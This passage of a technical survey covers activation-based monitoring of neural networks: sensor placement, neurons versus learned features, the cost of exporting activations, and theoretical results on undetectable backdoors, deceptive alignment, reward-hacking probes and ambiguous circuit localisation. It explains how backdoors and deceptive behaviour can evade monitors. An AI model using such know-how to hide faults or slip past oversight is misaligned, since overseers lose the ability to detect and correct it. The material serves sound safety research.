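The original run gave the best result in every model, but it beat the best altered rerun by at most 0.014. It also led in a second task, in which a model reviewing a code change might obey an instruction hidden in the contributor's notes. Changing the wording worsened the results far more than changing the format did.

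Confidence is a strong baseline here as well. If the model only slightly preferred the hinted answer, it would probably have answered differently without the hint, and the size of that preference, measured as a gap in log-probabilities, reaches an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 with no trained monitor. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on posts where paraphrasing changes the model's unhinted answer. Monitors that read activations from the original run did best on those posts in all four models, often by a wider margin than usual, so the average scores don't show where the original activations help most.

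The original activations also helped monitors that saw only the run *without* the hint and had to predict whether a hint would change the answer. The advantage therefore does not depend on observing the model while it uses the hint.

Every rerun used the same network, so these results do not show that text alone is enough. Oldfield and colleagues also kept only posts where the model followed the hint in the paraphrased version too, which may have made the reruns more similar to the originals than usual. Still, replaying the exact text gave nearly the same performance as the live activations, so a developer who keeps the text usually does not need to store the activations. It is unknown whether the original run's advantage grows on long tasks with more than two possible answers.

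### Neurons, directions and learned features

At a given layer, a monitor can read individual neurons, weighted sums of activations (*directions*, as in a linear probe) or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A reversible change of coordinates loses no information, so it does not affect which faults a monitor can distinguish if the monitor reads all the activations. The choice of coordinates matters when the monitor reads only a few numbers, or when people have to understand them.

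A neuron here is a hidden unit in an MLP block. It adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running sum $h_\ell$. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives the standard argument against reading neurons one by one, which is that each contributes to several features in ways that vary with context. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these features, but they lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing one layer's activations with the best reconstructions available at the time usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

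The lost part may be the part a monitor needs. In GPT-2, Carmichael found that the direction carrying the error signal was almost perpendicular to the one in which the activations vary most, and that sparse autoencoders partly obscured it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that neurons had been readable all along. The classic counterexample was a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape common to both. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these sets of activations have one main job and 7% have two related jobs. Another 2–4% remain unexplained, and even 2%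 is tens of thousands in a model with more than a million neurons. Cammarata stresses that the figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one considers a single job.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so explaining a behaviour need not take more neurons than features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one Qwen model at each step, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons also let a judge model predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

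That sparsity figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the share of neurons needed per token in 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. A monitor of a larger model would therefore have more neurons to read.

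*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. It uses the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a linear readout of a layer's concepts, built by averaging derivatives over many token positions. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron contributes "John" in both cases.

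In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The meaning of a neuron's output also stayed roughly the same when they moved it to most other layers. This would make sensor placement easier, since a monitor could interpret outputs from different layers in the same way. But the "John" neuron does not reveal which John is meant, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. A single neuron is therefore likely to be a poor sensor for a fault that training has spread over many neurons.

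*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as sensors. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Trained classifiers are therefore the better choice for a fault with good labelled examples, and neurons are more useful when there are none.

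Many researchers remain unconvinced that networks are "clean". In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the idea little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates in the same report that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. His estimate could be right even if most neurons have one main job, because a label for every neuron would not explain how they work together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an old image classifier, the main directions of variation gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did. That is weak evidence about modern language models, whose architecture is very different.

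### The cost of collecting activations

Developers may soon need activations from everyday use as well as from experiments. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read.

The quantity of data is the main obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B produces 131,000 hidden-state numbers per token, which take up 262 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A conversation of 760 tokens produces about 200 megabytes. The graphics processor computes these numbers quickly, but its connection to the rest of the machine limits how fast it can transfer them.

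Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built a tool that copies activations into a separate buffer and exports them while the model keeps running. With seven measuring points per layer, batches of requests took 0.4–6.8% longer to process, compared with 34–60% longer using the standard method in the PyTorch machine-learning library. In live service, the tool's average overhead was about 6%. But when they turned on all 325 measuring points while the model processed prompts, the connection overloaded and the overhead reached 575–726%.

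An operator can prevent such delays by letting the tool skip some requests when the buffer fills up. This is risky when the trigger is rare, because the skipped request may be the only one that contains it. A linear probe that runs on the graphics processor avoids most of the problem because it exports only one score per token, but the developer must decide beforehand what to look for. Keeping the text and rerunning suspicious conversations lets the developer apply new probes later, but the warning then comes after the fact.

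Reading activations can also alter the computation slightly. At most of the points Yu and colleagues tried, reading the activations left the output identical to the last bit. Reading the attention keys at 16-bit precision changed the output, because the software could no longer merge certain operations and rounded the numbers differently. The attention scores could not be read without further changes to the software, because the fast attention code never stores them.

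### What a placement rule would need

A placement rule for networks would choose the set of measurements $S$ that best separates the most easily confused pair of explanations, within a budget $B$:

$$\max_S \; \min_{i \neq j} \; D_{i,j}(S) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \text{cost}(S) \le B$$

Here $D_{i,j}(S)$ is the distinguishability of explanation $i$ from explanation $j$ given the measurements in $S$, and "healthy" is one of the explanations. The output probabilities should always be in $S$, since they take almost no effort to collect and any other measurement is useful only for the information it adds to them. Measurements must also be judged together, because two neighbouring layers may each score well but carry nearly the same information.

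These effects can already be measured, and developers can also estimate $D_{i,j}$ for particular faults if they have labelled examples. Carmichael's controls for confidence would work for any labelled target. Some targets are real misalignment faults. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. But most such work compares one fault with healthy behaviour, so there are few estimates of how well a set of measurements distinguishes two faults.

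The minimum is also taken over a list of faults, and nobody has a complete list. Every estimate of $D_{i,j}$ depends on the prompts used, which may not include the trigger. Nobody can yet calculate $D_{i,j}$ from a network's design, either. The Pythia models differ in ways that no known rule predicts, and the 1.4B model would have passed a test at step 1,000 but failed it at the end of training. For now, a developer has to train the network before measuring $D_{i,j}$, and measure it again after every further round of training.

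## Faults that no efficient test can find

If a probe does no better than guessing, the activations may contain no trace of the fault, or they may contain one that the probe cannot extract. Distinguishability measures what the best conceivable analysis could achieve with unlimited computing power, so it does not separate these possibilities, and a real analyst may achieve far less. For example, the product of two 1,000-digit primes determines both primes, but nobody knows a practical way to find them from it on an ordinary computer.

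Call a test's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate its *advantage*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The largest advantage that any test could have is the *total variation distance* between the measurements of healthy and faulty systems. Theorists call a test *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input (polynomial time). There are then three possibilities:

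| Trace of the fault | Best advantage of any test | Best advantage of an efficient test |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | near 0 | near 0 |
| Present but out of reach | near 1 | near 0 |
| Within reach | near 1 | near 1 |

Problems covered by Varga's rank conditions never fall in the middle row, because standard matrix calculations find a suitable filter whenever one exists. Neural network problems can fall in any of the three rows.

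### Detectors that must work against every attack

Unlimited computing power does not help a detector that has too little information about the fault. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study attackers who replace a fraction of a network's $N$ training examples with their own. The detector receives the trained weights and some clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker tampered with the data.

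Their impossibility theorem covers even a detector with a much easier task, which sees the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean examples. Let $|\mathcal X|$ be the number of possible examples, and let the total variation distance between clean and planted examples be at least $1-\beta$. A detector that errs with probability at most $\alpha$ against every such attack needs

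$$N\,(N+L) \;\ge\; L\,\big(\beta|\mathcal X|-1\big), \qquad \text{where } L = \log\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

For large $|\mathcal X|$, the smallest $N$ that satisfies this grows like $\sqrt{\beta|\mathcal X|}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the bound is in the tens for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, but about $10^{942}$ for the handwritten digits of MNIST. For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about $10^{22}$ texts.

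The same square root appears in the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all possible values, and planted ones over a randomly chosen thousandth of them. The two distributions are almost completely different, but someone who doesn't know which thousandth the attacker chose sees only random values from either one, and can't tell them apart until values start to repeat.

Real data are much more structured than this. Photographs occupy a tiny, orderly part of the space of possible images, and a detector designed for a particular kind of change can use that structure. If the detector were also given the attacker's distribution, and the attacker had replaced half of the data, a single training example would be enough to reduce the error to about 25%. Pichler and colleagues therefore conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the attack or the data, but stress that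 detection can work in specific settings. They also observe that, for nearly all published defences, the reported results cover only backdoored models, so the false-alarm rates on clean models are unknown.

### Undetectable backdoors

In other cases the fault leaves a trace, but no efficient test can find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of such backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The network works well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

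An honest training procedure returns a classifier $h$, and a dishonest one returns $\tilde h$ together with a key. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish $\tilde h$ from $h$ with more than a negligible advantage. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the problem size $n$ grows. *Black-box undetectability* holds against tests that only query the network, and *white-box undetectability* also holds against tests with access to its weights.

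Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, any training procedure can be given a black-box undetectable backdoor. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nearly all of cryptography depends on them. An auditor who reads the weights might notice the mechanism and be able to show that the network has been tampered with, but even then could not efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree.

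Their white-box theorems cover two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights. The theorem for a layer of cosines assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the one for a layer of $\max(0,\cdot)$ units assumes that certain hidden patterns in random data are hard to find. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Unlike Haralambiev's corollary, these theorems have a proof that covers the weights. They don't cover deep networks whose weights all come from training, and it is an open question whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

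Some backdoors can survive further training. For every network, there is another of similar size, one layer deeper, that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever the training objective. A little extra training by the client may therefore have no effect on a black-box backdoor.

Averaging a network's answers over many slightly perturbed copies of an input can disarm a backdoor without detecting it, because the averaging cancels any trigger much smaller than the perturbations. The method needs a limit on the size of the trigger, and an attacker who knows the size of the perturbations can use a larger trigger. Stronger perturbations also make the network less accurate.

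### A game between an attacker and a defender

A monitor that runs while the network is in use has an easier task than the bank, because it only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this task into a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$.
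2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw further examples from $\mathcal D$, and must accept or reject.

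The class $\mathcal F$ is *$\varepsilon$-defendable* with confidence $1-\delta$ if one method of defence wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose $f$ before seeing it. Christiano and colleagues show why with functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing $x^*$, they would make $f$ return 1 only at $x^*$, and $f^*$ return 1 only at some other random input. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would then receive a function with a randomly placed 1 and an unrelated input on which it returns 0. The defender could only guess, because the attacker would have removed an existing backdoor instead of inserting one.

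Under the actual rules, with all inputs equally likely, $f$ almost certainly returns 0 at the trigger, so $f^*$ must return 1 there. The defender wins nearly every time by rejecting whenever the output is 1.

### The threshold for a defender with unlimited time

How rare the altered answers must be depends on the flexibility of the class. Its *VC dimension* $d$ is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For the functions with a single 1, $d = 1$. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender with unlimited time can reach is

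$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender is nearly certain to win if $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/d$.

Above the threshold, the attacker can take $d$ inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, make them equally likely, and choose the pattern of $f$ at random. The attacker then flips the answer at $x^*$ alone, which changes $1/d$ of the answers. The result is also a random pattern, so nothing about it looks unusual.

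Below the threshold, the defender can decide by majority vote. For each vote, the defender draws fresh examples of the received function, uses them to predict the function's output at the received input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. If most predictions disagree with the actual output, the defender rejects.

A prediction from $m-1$ examples is wrong with probability at most $d/m$. More examples lower this bound, but with too many, some will probably come from inputs that the attacker altered. With $m \approx 1/(5\varepsilon)$, the chance of this is at most one in five per vote, and taking the majority of many votes keeps those votes from deciding the outcome. The defender then loses with probability at most about $15\,d\,\varepsilon$. This bound is 1.5% for $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, but for the same $d$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000 it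 exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

A rare trigger therefore takes longer to turn up in testing, but a monitor has a better chance of recognising it when it arrives, because only a strange function departs from its usual pattern on so few inputs. This advantage is hard to exploit in large networks because they are so flexible. The VC dimension of ordinary feedforward networks, a measure of that flexibility, is at least roughly their number of weights. With eight billion weights, the bound guarantees a loss rate below 10% only for triggers rarer than about one input in a trillion, and a trigger such as a year in the prompt is far more common.

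### What an efficient defender can do

The prediction method behind this theorem takes exponential time. A faster one exists whenever the class is *efficiently learnable*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, approximate any function in the class as closely as required from random examples. The defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions and leave the rest of the vote unchanged. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

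A class of functions can be defended against the attacker even when no efficient algorithm can learn it, at least in a standard theoretical model in which programs can consult a shared random function. One example is a class of unrelated random functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot replace one with another that differs on only a few inputs, as the rules require.

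Polynomial-size Boolean circuits can express any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. Christiano and colleagues prove that these circuits are not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a rewritten version came from. The attacker needs to change the circuit's answer on only one of its $2^n$ possible inputs. Even if the defender has the complete circuit and is given the trigger, no polynomial-time method can detect the trigger noticeably better than guessing.

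A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, because $d$ grows only polynomially with $n$ while $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially. The fault therefore leaves a trace that an efficient defender cannot find, even with white-box access.

It is unknown whether the theorem extends to shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the computation behind a single token is shallow in this sense, although a long chain of thought is not.

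### Reading the mechanism

A defender can sometimes do much better by looking at how a function reaches its answer, as with decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. For trees of polynomial size and uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only has to check the leaf's depth and reject the input if the leaf is too deep.

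To see why, suppose that $f$ reaches a leaf at depth $k$ on the trigger, and $f^*$ reaches one at depth $k^*$. Together the two paths fix at most $k + k^*$ bits, and the functions disagree on every input that shares those bits. Hence

$$\varepsilon \ge 2^{-(k+k^*)}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, at least one of the leaves has a depth of 20 or more. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches that depth with probability at most $1000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. A defender who rejects inputs that reach depth 20 therefore has false-alarm and miss rates of at most about 0.1% each.

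This defence never runs the tree on another input, so it is faster than any learning algorithm could be. Christiano and colleagues call such defences *mechanistic*. They resemble how an activation monitor is meant to work, but few examples exist. A counterexample by Thomas Read shows that a backdoor in a Boolean formula can evade one natural defence, which is to raise an alarm when a gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. The backdoored formula gives a wrong answer on only one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each combination with probability at least 1/8. Learned anomaly detectors for activations could fail for the same reason, since a rare behaviour need not involve any rare intermediate value.

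### Where the analogy with deceptive alignment fails

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a network behaves cooperatively only while it detects signs of training. In this analogy, $\mathcal D$ is the training data, $f$ is a fully cooperative network, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input on which it stops cooperating.

They think the main flaw is the assumption that the trigger is random. A deceptive network's trigger would come from its architecture and training data, so there is no reason to expect it to be random. The voting defence may depend heavily on randomness, because its votes come from newly trained approximations of the network, and a process like the one that produced the deception might produce it again. They consider mechanistic defences more promising, because a monitor that could find the mechanism by which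 a network determines that it is in training would not need the trigger to be random.

The false-alarm guarantee applies only to inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$, but users send inputs that differ from the training data in many harmless ways.

The game is too pessimistic in another respect, because it gives the defender only the finished function, whereas a developer also has the training data and a record of the whole training process. Christiano and colleagues think this extra information may be enough to find the trigger even in a network that is hard to interpret. In their circuit theorem, a defender who knew the secret the attacker used to build $f^*$ could easily find the trigger.

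### Backdoors that leave almost no trace in the weights

A theorem of July 2026 makes a stronger claim than white-box undetectability. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show that a dishonest trainer can produce networks whose weights are *statistically* close to honest ones, so that even a test with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage. The theorem covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

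- The first layer is a fixed matrix of normally distributed random numbers, which compresses $n$ inputs into a much smaller number $m$.
- The remaining layers, taken together as a function $g$, neither shrink nor stretch distances too much: $c_1\lVert u-v\rVert \le \lVert g(u)-g(v)\rVert \le c_2\lVert u-v\rVert$ for fixed positive $c_1$ and $c_2$.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

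These constraints still allow useful learning. A network that met them helped classify pictures of clothing with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

For a network that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored versions is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when all the weights are visible. With a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, this is around 1%. The distance approaches zero as $n/m$ grows, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a simple, efficient test can distinguish the two nearly as well as this bound allows. Since evidence adds up across independent samples, an auditor would need on the order of $n/m$ separately backdoored networks, about 10,000 in this example, to distinguish them from honest ones with confidence.

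The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a different one with nearly identical output. In a system that compares faces, for instance, such a pair could make two people look identical. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a tiny change to the input causes a large change in the output. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find even one pair with outputs nearly as close without the backdoor. The cosine networks of Goldwasser and colleagues have no comparable guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues report that anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in those networks than the backdoor provides.

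The theorem doesn't show that a trainer can hide a misaligned goal. Honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too, so the dishonest trainer differs mainly in knowing where one is. The statistical closeness even rules out hiding most goals in this way. For any property that a network might have, including a goal,

$$\Pr[\text{backdoored network has it}] \le \Pr[\text{honest network has it}] + \text{total variation distance}$$

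If honest training almost never produces a certain goal, backdoored training almost never does either. The theorem also doesn't cover language models, because they learn their first layer and their later layers can shrink distances almost to nothing. Barbero and colleagues found, for example, that long strings of ones end in nearly identical hidden states.

### The lattice results of November 2026

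A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and the relevant problems amount to finding unusually short vectors in it. In November 2026, Anthropic published new results on such problems, found by an internal Claude model. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed them in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). According to CIRG, the main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about *structured* lattices in only slightly more than polynomial time. Structured lattices have extra algebraic symmetry.

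The backdoor theorems assume that problems on lattices without such structure are hard. Anthropic reported no improvement in classical or quantum attacks on these lattices, and CIRG considers its other findings evidence for their security. The theorems' assumptions therefore still stand.

A future attack on unstructured lattices would affect only part of the theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues. Other people could then find the pairs of inputs that only the trainer can find now. But nobody would be better able to tell a backdoored network from an honest one, because the closeness of their weights doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption.

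### The cost of verifying a network

Instead of searching for a fault, a developer could try to prove that a network has none. *Verification* means deciding whether a property holds for every possible input. Großmann collects several results on how hard this is:

| Kind of network | Difficulty of verification |
|---|---|
| Networks of $\max(0,\cdot)$ units, simple properties | NP-complete |
| Transformers whose attention reads only one position at a time, simple properties | EXPSPACE-complete |
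| Feedforward networks, non-trivial alignment properties | NP-hard |
| Architectures that can run any program, non-trivial alignment properties | undecidable |

An NP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which few researchers expect. An EXPSPACE-complete problem provably needs more than polynomial memory. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

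These are all worst-case results, as Großmann notes. They show that no efficient method works for every network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. The cryptographic theorems are more worrying because they concern networks that a dishonest trainer can generate at will, nearly all of which are hard to examine.

Some lower bounds of this kind assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the best-known NP-complete problem takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so those bounds no longer have a valid proof, though NP-completeness itself is unaffected. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses,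 far more than any computer could store.

### Ordinary training is not a cryptographer

The backdoor theorems involve someone who holds a secret or chooses the fault with the defender's method in mind. Gradient descent does neither, so the theorems are arguably weak evidence about faults that arise by accident. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. Goldwasser and colleagues' dishonest trainer also has to manipulate the random numbers, which a developer controls when training a network in-house.

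The objection is much weaker for a company that downloads a network or pays someone else to train it. Such a company is in the bank's position, and the theorems apply to it as far as their assumptions about the architecture hold.

Hard problems can arise even in models built in-house, without anyone designing them. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that random compressing matrices are a standard tool in machine learning, and that their near-collisions are hard to find although nobody tried to hide them. This is a mild example of accidental cryptographic hardness, since nothing suggests that harmful behaviour would be hidden in the same way.

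A network can also be unreadable without being cryptographically secure. Christiano and colleagues find it much more plausible that training obfuscates a network in this informal sense than in the cryptographic one. Their theorems don't show how hard such a network would be to diagnose, and better tools could make it easier.

Training a network against a monitor's alarms also creates a kind of adversary, one that in effect knows the defender's method, as the attacker does in the game. This falls far short of a cryptographic guarantee that faults are undetectable, but a monitor can fail under much weaker conditions.

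Access to the training process is the best reason for optimism, although its value depends on the fault. Searching the sleeper agent's training data would turn up the 2024 prompts with insecure answers. If a deceptively aligned network behaved well on every training example, the data would contain no example of the fault, and the developer would have to look for its origin in the saved checkpoints. No one has yet proved how much such access would help. Christiano and colleagues call for versions of their game in which the defender learns how the function came about.

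## Why the evidence may not single out a faulty component

When a monitor finds a fault in a network, a developer who wants to repair it will usually want to know which part is responsible. Finding that part is called *localisation*. It is isolation applied to the parts of a network, and it fails in the same way when two explanations predict the same measurements. The developer can switch off any part and see how the network's behaviour changes, a test called *ablation*, but the results often support several incompatible answers.

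### Many explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation must specify a *circuit*, the subset of neurons and connections where a computation happens, and what that circuit computes. It is identifiable if it is the only explanation that meets the agreed criteria.

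Researchers trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. When they ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs can have an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Both readings fit the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, and about 45,500 in total.

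The opposite strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, researchers overwrite those neurons with the values they take on another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two different algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, with 159 ways to place them in the same network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Some of the interpretations differ only trivially, since adding a superfluous connection to a circuit makes a new circuit. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit does not single out one interpretation.

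### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but a search can still find different circuits that perform the same task. A standard test task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do this, penalizing the reuse of connections from circuits already found. Two of the circuits chose the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Across 20 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

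Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains many working mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. The evidence that these mechanisms are active in normal use is weaker than the evidence that they work. The search could choose any subset of the roughly 32,500 connections, and some subsets may produce the right name in a way that the intact network does not.

The criterion was also lenient, because it only required the right name to be more probable than the wrong one. With another search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their connections under a similar task-specific criterion, but 34% when the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from using a lenient criterion.

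### Which neurons change an answer

In a demonstration of localisation from Goodfire's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" after 18 neurons are removed. Removing 18 random neurons has little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it. Yavuz's experiments use three smaller models and different neurons, so they do not test the original claim.

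The questions take two steps to answer. For example, one might ask who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons with large measured or estimated effects on the *margin*, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the intermediate one. Yavuz then replaced these neurons' activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

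| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons reverse the preference | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each do so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never reversed the preference. The smallest subset that did had one to eight neurons, depending on the question. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to reverse it.

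Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. A margin of 4 means the right answer is about 55 times as probable as the intermediate one. Yavuz calls this result exploratory, having chosen the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

The same pattern would appear if each of the 12 neurons simply lowered the margin by 0.5. With a margin of 2, any five neurons would reverse the preference, and the 12 contain two separate sets of five. With a margin of 4, it would take nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Whether a set of neurons looks unique therefore depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer.

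### What removing a neuron means

The conclusion can also depend on what replaces the neuron's activation. *Zero ablation* sets it to zero, while *resampling* uses the value it had on another input. In a separate experiment on capital cities with Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz found that zero-ablating 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, but resampling them from other questions had almost no effect.

These neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, typically 2.53 with deviations of about 0.12. Setting them to zero removed a constant that the network relies on, but apparently no information about Paris. The neurons had still passed the usual checks, since zeroing random neurons had no such effect and the result held on new questions. The two methods agreed on the two-step questions, where resampling neurons chosen by their zero-ablation effect did about as much damage as setting them to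 zero.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale on which to compare such interventions. Take a neuron that helps a model judge whether a statement is true, and a pair of statements that differ only in whether they are true. Let $m$ be the neuron's average activation over the pair, and $\Delta$ its activation on the other statement minus that on the current one. Setting the neuron to the value $v$ then corresponds to a dose of

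$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about which of the two statements was given, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. If its activation is 4 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, then $m = 3$, and zero ablation gives a dose of −3 on the true statement and +3 on the false one. Instead of removing the signal, it triples its size in both cases and also reverses it for the true statement.

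### Backups and counterweights

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. In GPT-2, three attention heads normally contribute much of the signal for the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's margin over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight backup heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both sets of heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

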